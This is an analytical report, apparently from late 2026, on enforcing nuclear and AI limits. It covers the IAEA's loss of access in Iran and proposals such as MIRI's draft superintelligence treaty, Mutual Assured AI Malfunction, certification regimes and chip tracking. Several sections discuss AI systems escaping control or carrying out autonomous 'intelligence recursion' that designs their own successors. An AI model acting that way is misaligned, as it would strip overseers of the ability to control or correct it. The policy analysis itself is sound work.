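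Nobody outside Iran has been able to check. The inspectors withdrew for safety in June 2025, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with them. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes what followed. In September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. In November, the agency's board demanded an account of the uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day. Early in 2026, satellite pictures showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. The agency asked to visit, and Iran refused.

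Iran let inspectors into nearly all its undamaged sites at least once between the two wars, as PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reported in February 2026. Since the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, inspectors have seen only the nuclear power plant at Bushehr. They have never visited a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and do not know exactly where it is. Rafael Grossi, who heads the agency, told the Security Council in October that he had seen no sign of repairs at the bombed sites, according to Business Standard's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear sites hit in US strikes*. His remark is good evidence about the known sites, because satellites can watch them, but it provides little evidence about any workshop that nobody has found.

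Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argues that blaming Iran for inspectors' loss of access confuses cause and effect and treats the victim as the aggressor (PressTV, Iranian state television, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran has told the agency that inspections cannot resume until the American military threat ends, according to JNS (*IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no technical obstacle keeps the inspectors out and accuse Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

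Iran had been restricting inspectors since 2021, well before the bombing of Natanz, and it is still legally required to admit them. But inspectors were still measuring the uranium in early June 2025, and they lost track of it because of the attack. A government that expects more bombing also has a reason not to reveal where its most valuable material is.

### The war of 2026

Trump gave Iran's nuclear ambitions as a main reason for the new war, alongside its missiles and its support for armed groups. After two months of bombing, American intelligence had not changed its estimate of how long Iran would need to build a weapon, according to Middle East Eye's *US intel says war Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear programme* (2026). Most of the bombs fell outside nuclear sites, though the IAEA recorded damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a plant that made heavy water.

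Power reactors have also come close to being damaged. Satellite images showed a damaged structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr. Grossi told the IAEA's board that a drone damaged electrical equipment at the Barakah nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates on 17 May, and that the plant then needed its diesel generators (IAEA, 2026). Radiation levels there stayed normal.

Counts of the dead in Iran range from about 3,400 (the United Nations humanitarian office) to 7,650 (the Kurdish rights group Hengaw). Lebanon's health ministry has counted almost 4,400 more deaths in the fighting there. These figures include soldiers and militiamen. The war had several aims, so it would be wrong to attribute every death to enforcing nuclear rules.

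A ceasefire began in April and collapsed in July. In early December the American navy was blockading Iran's ports and had turned away 163 ships, while Iran was trying to keep the Strait of Hormuz closed and oil cost over 30 per cent more than before the war, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Trump said on 4 December that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had formed a government. By then Israel's defence minister had accused Iran of also developing chemical weapons, without giving details, and Iran dismissed the charge as propaganda, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

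Iran is still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it has promised not to build nuclear weapons, but it may leave. The Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose Iran's supreme leader, has called withdrawal a "necessity", and several members of parliament openly want a bomb, according to Gândul's *Iranul ia în calcul dezvoltarea bombei atomice*, a Romanian report. The head of parliament's security committee said in TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* that withdrawal bills are ready and parliament could pass one quickly if the leadership decided to leave. These threats are partly a bargaining tool, and officials say they have made no decision. But the strikes have strengthened the Iranians who argue that only a nuclear weapon would have prevented the attacks.

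### Do strikes deter other governments?

A strike that fails to stop its target might still deter other countries. After the American raids of June 2025, the strategist Matthew Kroenig argued that any leader tempted to start an illegal nuclear programme must now expect a possible "devastating confrontation with the Pentagon". *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem*, an opinion piece in The Hill, rejects the idea that bombing is a promising new approach to arms control.

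It is too early to judge whether the 2025 raids will deter other governments, but at least three pursued nuclear programmes after the bombing of Osirak more than forty years ago. Iran revived its nuclear work in the mid-1980s, Libya bought enrichment equipment in the 1990s, and Syria began its reactor around 2001. All three were hostile to Israel and knew what had happened to Iraq. Some other government may have quietly dropped the idea of a nuclear programme, but, as with sanctions, that would leave little trace.

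The governments that went ahead with weapons programmes seem to have learned how to survive an attack. Fuhrmann and Kreps noted in 2012 that Iran had spread its programme over many sites, probably because it had seen the attacks on Iraq and Syria. Iran had also built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain.

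## What enforcement has been proposed for AI?

Proposals for enforcing a code on AI range from refusing to trade with careless countries to bombing data centres. No government has adopted any of them, but some are detailed enough to compare with the record of sanctions and strikes against weapons programmes.

### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose researchers think superintelligence could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a treaty text of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. Members would promise not to build superintelligence, and to stop anyone in their territory from building it, until researchers know how to do so safely,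 which might take decades.

A promise about superintelligence alone would be hard to enforce, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before its developer trains it. The draft therefore limits things inspectors can count.

One limit would apply to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. Further training of models that existed before the agreement would have a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP, because people have already downloaded many of these models and no one can recall them.

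Developers had passed the main ceiling well before the draft appeared. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times as much computation as the draft would allow, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling by mid-2025. They set it low because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability, which falls to a third each year according to an estimate they cite. At that rate, after four years a run of about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP would produce a model as capable as a 10²⁴ FLOP run does now, and it would only just need approval. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips.

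Inspectors would also count chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips, would have to be in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would spare nearly all hobbyists. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of these chips, working at half their maximum speed, would take 7.3 days to reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴. Someone with a single small cluster could therefore pass the lower threshold in secret, but would take much longer to reach the upper one.

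Members would have 120 days to find their larger chip clusters and move them to monitored sites. This would make the chips easier to inspect, and easier to disable if a member broke the agreement. But Fuhrmann and Kreps found that nuclear programmes were easier to attack when their equipment was concentrated, so a government planning to cheat would have a strong reason to keep some chips elsewhere.

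The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first members of its Executive Council. The Council would take active decisions only by consensus, giving each country a veto. Scher and colleagues chose these two because most frontier development happens there. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

Other countries would have a reason to join because members could own and buy AI chips under supervision, while sales of chips and chip-making equipment to non-members would normally be forbidden. The Montreal Protocol used restrictions on CFC trade in much the same way.

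*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a workshop paper, uses the draft as a working model to study how inspectors could check compliance with a research ban, since rival countries would not trust each other to enforce one at home.

### From a complaint to a penalty

Under Article XI, a member that suspected another of cheating would notify the accused country and the Council. The accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself, compared with up to ten days for a similar reply under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues wanted a procedure fast enough that members would wait for a ruling before acting on their own.

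If the explanation was not good enough, the accuser could ask the Council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The accused country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision. In the meantime, officials from another member could search people and vehicles leaving the site. A country would face at most 20 such inspections a year unless the Council changed the limit.

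If the Council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring or tighter limits on the country's AI work, make the country give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. It could also recommend "Protective Actions", the draft's term for sabotage, seizure and attack.

This procedure would probably work best against countries that are not on the Council. If the United States accused China of hiding a data centre, China could veto the inspection and, if the consensus rule is read literally, the finding of a violation. The United States could do the same if China accused it. The Soviet Union's Security Council veto gave it similar protection under the Biological Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues partly allow for this by having the two countries check on each other with their own intelligence services. But if one found convincing evidence against the other, the Council could do little,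 and the accuser might turn to Article XII.

### Sabotage, seizure and strikes

Article XII, which rests on a claimed right of self-defence, would let any member act without the Council's permission. The member would need "credible evidence" that someone was breaking the agreement's limits to build superintelligence, or was about to do so. The target could be a government or a private group, whether or not it belonged to the agreement. Scher and colleagues include non-members because they believe that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone.

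Because it would be difficult to prove what a developer was trying to build, the draft agreement tells members to assume that any unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, a machine smarter than all of humanity. This presumption would apply even to a company that trained an oversized translation model without permission. The agreement's technical body could exempt safe projects, such as self-driving cars or medical tools, but only if the developer had asked first.

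Members would normally have to try milder measures before attacking. The draft lists trade restrictions and other economic sanctions, limits on assets, visa bans, and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. Members could skip these steps in an emergency or when time was short. Sanctions often take years to work, but a developer can finish a large training run in months, so governments might use this exception often.

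If milder measures failed, members could sabotage the work with cyberattacks, seize chips, or use military force to destroy AI hardware and the facilities that support it. Any such action would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Bombing a data centre would fail this test if a cyberattack could have stopped the training run.

Attackers would have to minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". This is a weak safeguard, because the attacker would decide what was practical and what the mission required. The ban on ulterior motives is firmer. Members could not use an attack to take territory or resources or overthrow a government, and could not occupy a country permanently.

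The attacker would also have to publish a statement when the attack began or as soon as security allowed. It would explain the attack's protective purpose, identify the activities and equipment under attack, and promise to stop once the target met stated conditions. This would provide some assurance, since the target would know how to end the attack.

Under the draft, other members would have to accept a "measured" action without retaliating or imposing sanctions on the attacker. This can reduce the risk of conflict among members, though a member whose own data centre had just been hit would find that promise hard to keep. It offers no protection against retaliation by non-members, who would not have made the promise.

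The Council would review each attack afterwards. If it found that the attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it could impose the penalties in Article XI on the attacker. But the United States and China could again veto any finding against themselves, and they are among the countries most able to carry out such attacks.

### Why write the threat down?

Similar treaties often leave the threat of force unstated. Scher and colleagues state it because they see deterrence as central to the agreement and think deterrence works better when governments know what to expect. Stating the threat also let them limit it, as with the ban on seizing territory.

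Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also work at the institute, make a similar case in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They want governments to make clear in advance that they would use force, so that nobody starts a forbidden project by miscalculation. To prevent human extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares would accept limited military action, or even war if the other side escalated.

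Yudkowsky and Soares expect that few governments would need to be threatened, because a leader who believed that superintelligence would kill everyone, including the leader's own family, would have nothing to gain by building it. They concede that a government might take the risk if it thought it had a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and only a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. In the deterrence calculation, such a government would see an enormous gain (B) from building it. The agreement's sponsors would therefore most need to threaten governments that do not share their view of the danger.

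Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the June 2025 strikes on Iran as precedents, but they caution that a precedent shows only that governments can take such steps, not that the steps will work. Their caution is justified, because none of these attacks resolved the underlying dispute for long.

Under some proposals, such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, rival powers would have no agreement but would deter each other by being ready to sabotage each other's AI projects. Others rely on a treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes one with the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, which itself sets no sanctions and authorises no attacks. Members would report suspected violations to the Security Council, settle their disputes peacefully, and rehearse emergency plans for halting a training run in their own territory. The Security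 Council could order sanctions or attacks, but the United States and China, the most likely violators, could both veto them. In September 2026 Miotti was still urging governments to act before "another warning shot", in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

### A penalty clause in ordinary treaties

Several proposals rely on economic and diplomatic pressure alone. In *The Need for Global Protections Against Existential Risks*, published in The Regulatory Review early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Regulatory Institute founder Manfred Kohler proposes that governments add an "existential risk sanction clause" to treaties on any subject whenever they amend them. The clause would let a country suspend its obligations towards another that failed to act against an urgent existential risk. Kohler considers a risk urgent if it is about to become unmanageable or if the cost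 of reducing it is rising fast. He does not mention AI, but the clause would cover any threat to all human life.

A country might have trade, aviation and tax treaties with the European Union that each contain the clause. If it refused to control a laboratory developing a deadly virus, the European Union could suspend one or all of them. A large power could begin alone by insisting on the clause in its own treaties, and each new treaty would increase the possible penalty. Kohler even proposes that governments scrap important treaties whose members refuse the clause and replace them with new ones among the countries that accept it.

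Such a broad penalty could itself do damage, because suspending a treaty usually hurts both sides, and some treaties, such as those on tracking diseases, help reduce the danger. Kohler proposes a separate agreement under which experts or government representatives would identify urgent risks by more than a simple majority. Until that agreement existed, each government would presumably judge for itself whether another country had failed to act, and could use the clause to escape a treaty it no longer liked.

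### Certification and trade limits

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a penalty tied more closely to the offence. An International AI Organization would check whether each country's laws and regulators met agreed safety standards, and would certify countries rather than companies. Members would ban imports of any goods whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell that country AI chips and other inputs.

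Civil aviation already works partly this way. If a country's regulator falls short of international safety standards, the United States can bar that country's airlines from operating in the US. Trager and colleagues also cite research showing that treaties with trade provisions are much more likely to achieve their aims.

After a notice period, a country might have to impose the same trade restrictions in its own laws to keep its certificate. A government that kept trading freely with an uncertified country would then risk losing its own access to members' markets. This is close to Axelrod's metanorm of punishing those who fail to punish. Trager and colleagues argue that this requirement would reverse the usual free-rider problem, because governments would have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the rules. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and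 Harack suggest that a few major economies could start the scheme and draw in the rest through trade.

The scheme leaves out AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes, which Trager and colleagues think needs separate rules. A country could therefore keep its certificate while its army worked on AI far more dangerous than any commercial product. The import ban would also be very hard to apply to a large economy. For example, so many companies now use American AI that few countries could stop buying everything made with it.

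LaForge and Orr (2026), in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, propose putting pressure on companies instead. Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union would open their combined market only to AI developers that met common safety requirements, including testing before release and independent audits. This could influence American companies even if the American government did not take part. It would have less effect on a model that a company used only internally, and almost none on a secret government project.

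Export controls could deny such a project chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that few companies make the essential parts. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all advanced processors, and three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Yet of the eight proposals for international AI agreements they compared, seven included on-site inspectors, but only three included export controls on AI chips and only two included limits on how many chips factories could make. Their comparison covers technical measures and leaves out penalties.

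### A standards body without inspectors

On 3 December 2026, Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed a simpler version of the certification scheme in *Foreign Affairs*. Trager (2026) thinks the United States and China are unlikely, for now, to agree to a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. A standards body would require less of them, and governments could set one up within months.

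The body would certify countries that met its standards, flag those that did not, and ask participants to exchange AI technology only with certified countries. Its standards might ban models that pose serious biological risks. They might also require strict supervision and a way to stop the process when AI systems develop their own successors with little human involvement. The Netherlands could then refuse to send chip-printing machines to a flagged country, South Korea could withhold memory chips, and Japan and Taiwan could withhold materials.

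The body would gather information without sending foreign inspectors into companies. For example, it could read American laws and executive orders to find out whether the United States requires developers to report AI incidents. It could also use data from companies that rent out computing power, and information that developers agreed to share. From these sources, it could learn what the rules were and get some idea of whether companies followed them, but it would be unlikely to discover a secret state laboratory with its own chips.

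Trager's main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 group of rich democracies created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It has since grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have promised to apply its standards. The FATF puts those with weak controls on a grey list and the worst on a black list. Grey-listing can deter investment and make banking more expensive, according to RUSI's *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud*. Trager adds that banks often stop doing business in black-listed countries because they fear huge fines and losing access to dollars. Private companies do much of the enforcement, and governments do not have to agree on each penalty.

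Countries can also get off the list, and knowing how to do so gives them a form of assurance. In June 2026 the FATF removed Namibia and Algeria from its grey list and added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina, according to the US Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). Iran remained on the black list.

Trager expects the United States and China to join, especially if their trading partners do. That may be optimistic, because joining would give other countries grounds to cut off AI trade with them.

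### What governments have adopted

The proposals differ mainly in what would bring a penalty and how far the penalty could go:

| Proposal | What would bring a penalty | Strongest measure |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Breaking limits on AI training, chips or research | Military attack |
| Miotti | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Report to the Security Council |
| The Regulatory Review | Failing to act against an urgent existential risk | Suspension of treaty obligations |
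| Trager and colleagues | Failing certification | Import bans and export controls |
| LaForge and Orr | A company's failure to meet safety requirements | Loss of market access |
| Trager | Falling short of published standards | Limits on AI trade |

By early December 2026 no government had adopted any of these proposals. The closest existing measures are American controls on exports of AI chips and chip-making equipment. They use the same means as some of the proposals, but their purpose is largely to preserve an American lead over China, and passing a safety test would not exempt China from them. In December 2025 the United States announced that it would lift some of the controls on chips for China.

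The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that it sets out what the companies "believe" they "should" do. The European Union's rules are binding and apply to foreign companies that sell there, much as LaForge and Orr recommend. But the EU has postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Haggard and McKinney's *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* (2026). It left its rules for general-purpose models unchanged.

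In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) saw little sign in June of an arms-control agreement on AI. The United States and China have since renewed talks on the subject. In *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander advise the two governments to share technical knowledge about testing and safety, and to keep arms control and export controls out of the discussion. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. One path they sketch also begins modestly, with a joint declaration, secure lines of communication and confidential reports on each country's most important AI systems. Negotiations over binding limits would come later.

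## Would these threats deter a state from building dangerous AI?

A government can threaten a rival's AI project without any treaty, and some strategists think such threats could prevent a race to superintelligence. The best-known version of this idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They argue that the United States and China can restrain each other without a shared code of ethics, because each has its own reasons to sabotage the other's bid for dominance through AI. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

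### How mutual sabotage would work

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states would try to stop a rival from finishing a superintelligence project because they would lose whether or not the rival could control the system. A state with sole control of superintelligence might invent weapons that made its rivals' nuclear arsenals useless, and a state that lost control of it would put everyone in danger. Rivals would worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves and design their own successors, because a lead of a few months might then become too large for anyone to close.

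Under MAIM, attacks would escalate in stages. A state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, then to missile or bomb attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The target could back down at any stage. Jacob Stokes, a former official in the Obama administration, has proposed a similar order for American attacks on a Chinese project, with bombing as the last resort, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*.

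Hendrycks and Khoja think these attacks are feasible for now. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt. Protecting all this would take time and money that a developer would rather spend on getting ahead.

The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but the two work differently. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike would be worthwhile. Let π be the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D the loss if it doesn't, and I the upfront loss. Striking is worthwhile only if the value of victory exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, a strike with an even chance of success is worthwhile only if victory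 is worth more than 1,020. If missile submarines cut the chance of success to 5 per cent, victory must be worth more than 19,200, so each side can safely wait.

In the paper's model of an AI race, waiting is not safe. A country that comes second loses almost everything if the leader succeeds, and suffers the same disaster as the leader if the system escapes control. It has no equivalent of a nuclear-armed submarine to retaliate with afterwards. MAIM therefore relies mainly on deterrence by denial, which means stopping the project in advance. Its proponents were not always clear about this. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which they published in TIME, said the United States should warn rivals that such projects "will provoke retaliation", but Hendrycks and Khoja later said that MAIM does not depend on retaliation.

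The argument assumes that coming first would bring overwhelming power. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, gives reasons to doubt that even very advanced AI could disarm a nuclear power. Governments can cut their nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and a surprise attack might still leave dozens of warheads ready to fire. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025 and could probably steal a leading model. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into a decisive one, and that no government can base its security on the hope that this won't happen. Governments do prepare for dangers they think unlikely, but MAIM requires them to risk war over such dangers, which they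 seldom do.

### Could a rival see the danger coming?

Spies and satellites can find data centres much more easily than they can find a better algorithm. Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost far less to develop than comparable American models, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. Arnold also expects frontier research to spread over many laboratories and sites, which would make it harder for any intelligence agency to monitor.

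A state that watches for the wrong signs might miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. For example, China might stockpile chips for a national cloud-computing service, and the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence.

False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose a rival makes a real bid in 20 years out of 1,000, and an intelligence agency recognises 90 per cent of real bids but also raises the alarm in 10 per cent of ordinary years. It would raise 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so about five in six would be false. These figures are invented, but when real bids are rare, even a good agency's alarms will mostly be false.

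Under the MAIM proposal, a state could use the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which later published the draft treaty, argues that this is circular. A state can't make a believable threat until it can see a rival's progress, but it would need that threat to get inspectors in. It could threaten something unrelated to AI instead, but governments have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

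Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also note that intelligence agencies would readily spy on rival AI projects, and that states could add formal inspections later. They are right that MAIM did not create the problem, but poor visibility still weakens deterrence, because a government has less reason to hold back when nobody can reliably observe what it is doing.

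### Where is the red line?

AI development has no warning sign as clear as the launch of a nuclear missile. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing" problem, because a country could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. If AI systems did 70 per cent of a laboratory's research one year and 80 per cent the next, it would be hard to say which step justified a war.

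MIRI's essay adds that AI abilities tend to advance together. Training a model to write better software, for example, will probably also make it better at AI research. Developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do, and they can often improve it a good deal after the main training. They may therefore not know how close they are to a red line, and a foreign government will know less than they do.

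Hendrycks and Khoja propose large-scale, fully autonomous AI research as the red line. They cite projections that such research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. MIRI argues in its essay that this could happen too fast for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if so, states could use inspections to enforce an earlier line.

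They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have suggested that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a very destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure. They haven't said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no one has taken down the American power grid. Laws also influence behaviour despite using vague words such as "reasonable".

An attack on the power grid is a poor comparison, because everybody would notice a nationwide blackout, whereas AI systems could take over a laboratory's research without any outward sign. An attacker would also gain little by stopping just short of a blackout, while AI developers gain a great deal by coming close to the point that would trigger retaliation. A system that does most of a laboratory's research is valuable long before it does all of it.

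### Would sabotage do more than delay?

A developer whose training run has been spoiled can restart from an earlier saved copy. An attack on the chips would have to reach many machines in different places before anyone turned off the power. According to MIRI's essay, even Stuxnet damaged only a small share of Iran's centrifuges. Its author had also watched or played through war games in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, and the attacks never halted development in any of them. The games are a small sample and reflect what the players believed, but their results are consistent with Stuxnet's limited effect.

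In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) pointed out that a country threatened with sabotage has little to lose by continuing its AI programme. It loses the programme if it gives it up or if it carries on and suffers an attack, but carrying on might succeed. The penalty in the deterrence calculation is therefore close to zero, so sabotage would have to be almost certain to work for the threat to deter.

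Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a rival keeps building dangerous AI. If other states reserve their worst threats for the riskiest methods, such as autonomous research, the rival may choose safer ones. It would also have to spend money protecting its data centres, and if it kept building despite repeated warnings, it would reveal its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to delay dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to a more dependable arrangement.

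This is a reasonable defence of a more modest policy. Delay is useful, as it was with sanctions, if governments use the time. But the policy would no longer fit its name well, because malfunction would not be assured.

Sabotage also has to come before training ends, because a later attack may destroy a data centre and leave the model intact. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but a single small cluster can run it afterwards. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training also leaves many copies on different machines, and nobody can reliably prove that a developer has deleted them all.

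### Would anyone carry out the threat?

A state threatened with sabotage can threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders considering an attack on an American AI project would have to weigh possible American domination in the future against a nuclear war that might begin within days, and they might prefer to accept domination. The United States could also warn that it would respond massively to any such attack, and it could hide or fortify its data centres.

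According to the RAND commentary, neither country is likely to be able to destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. It also predicts that each government would watch the other with growing suspicion, producing "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes how this could lead to war. A government that expects to be attacked as soon as it seems close to superintelligence has a reason to attack first, and the other government knows this.

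Hendrycks and Khoja attribute these dangers to the race itself. In their view, a country that sabotages a rival seeking total dominance is defending itself against an aggressor. Governments still regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand the stakes. They also recommend agreed warning steps to make a sudden attack less likely.

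Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That action looked more successful in September 2025 than it does now, after a second war. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Apart from American export controls, there is no public evidence that the United States or China has tried to cripple the other's AI development. Mazarr, who co-wrote the RAND commentary, finds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither government seems to expect a sudden and decisive loss. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment would justify an attack. If he is right, the deterrence that MAIM describes may never begin.

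### Finding hidden chips

Any agreement would be easier to enforce if inspectors knew where all the AI chips were. Koopmanschap and Barten divide this task into three parts: watching the chips in monitored sites, tracking new ones as they leave the factory, and finding those already hidden. They conclude that as dangerous training comes to need fewer chips, finding the hidden ones will be the first of these tasks to become impractical.

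Their figures come largely from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. It traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but think something like a million chips might be unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. The buildings Epoch AI had identified housed only about 15 per cent of all the chips, although it was looking only for large sites.

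Satellites can reliably recognise data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts of power, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Smaller ones look much more like ordinary commercial buildings. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but between 10,000 and 30,000 above a tenth of a megawatt. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study that sampled few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site, and a larger one could be hidden.

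This limit may not matter much for MAIM yet, because a frontier project could use ten times as many chips, but it matters a great deal for the draft treaty. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s would reach the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours, and 1,000 would reach it in less than two weeks. A cluster too small for satellites to recognise could therefore break the treaty's main rule within the five days that an accused government has to explain itself. Satellites alone can't enforce such a low ceiling, so the treaty would depend on sales records, informants and a complete count of chips.

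### The falling threshold

Better algorithms would also weaken the draft treaty's limits. If research cuts the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take 10²⁴/gᵗ after t years. The computation needed will fall to the treaty's lower threshold of 10²² FLOP when gᵗ = 100, which is after ln 100/ln g years.

Barnett cites estimates of g ranging from 3 to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates it at about 6.

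| Yearly efficiency gain | Computation needed after two years | Time to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.1 years |

Limits on computing power would have to keep falling to cover the same abilities, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters. Better chips also make clusters harder to find, because the same computation fits in a smaller building. At some point a single consumer graphics chip might be enough to train a dangerous model, and Barnett thinks the controls would then probably become unworkable.

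Barnett thinks any pause longer than a few months would probably need some restriction on research, such as the draft treaty's ban on work to make training more efficient. The ban would not have to be perfect. If it reduced the yearly efficiency gain from 6 times to 1.5 times, the compute needed for training would take more than 11 years to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP, instead of 2.6.

Research is harder to inspect than chips. Barnett suggests tracking leading AI researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Fairly few people can do frontier AI research, so other governments might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret programme. But researchers can move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and governments may be unwilling to open classified laboratories even if they have nothing to hide. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, interviewing people will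 reveal much less. Governments would therefore have to impose the ban before AI research became fully automated, while many people still doubted that it was necessary.

### Will governments enforce the limits?

Barnett, who works at MIRI, accepts that leaders might be unwilling to commit to military action, which would weaken deterrence. But he argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI developers would probably be worried enough to punish others.

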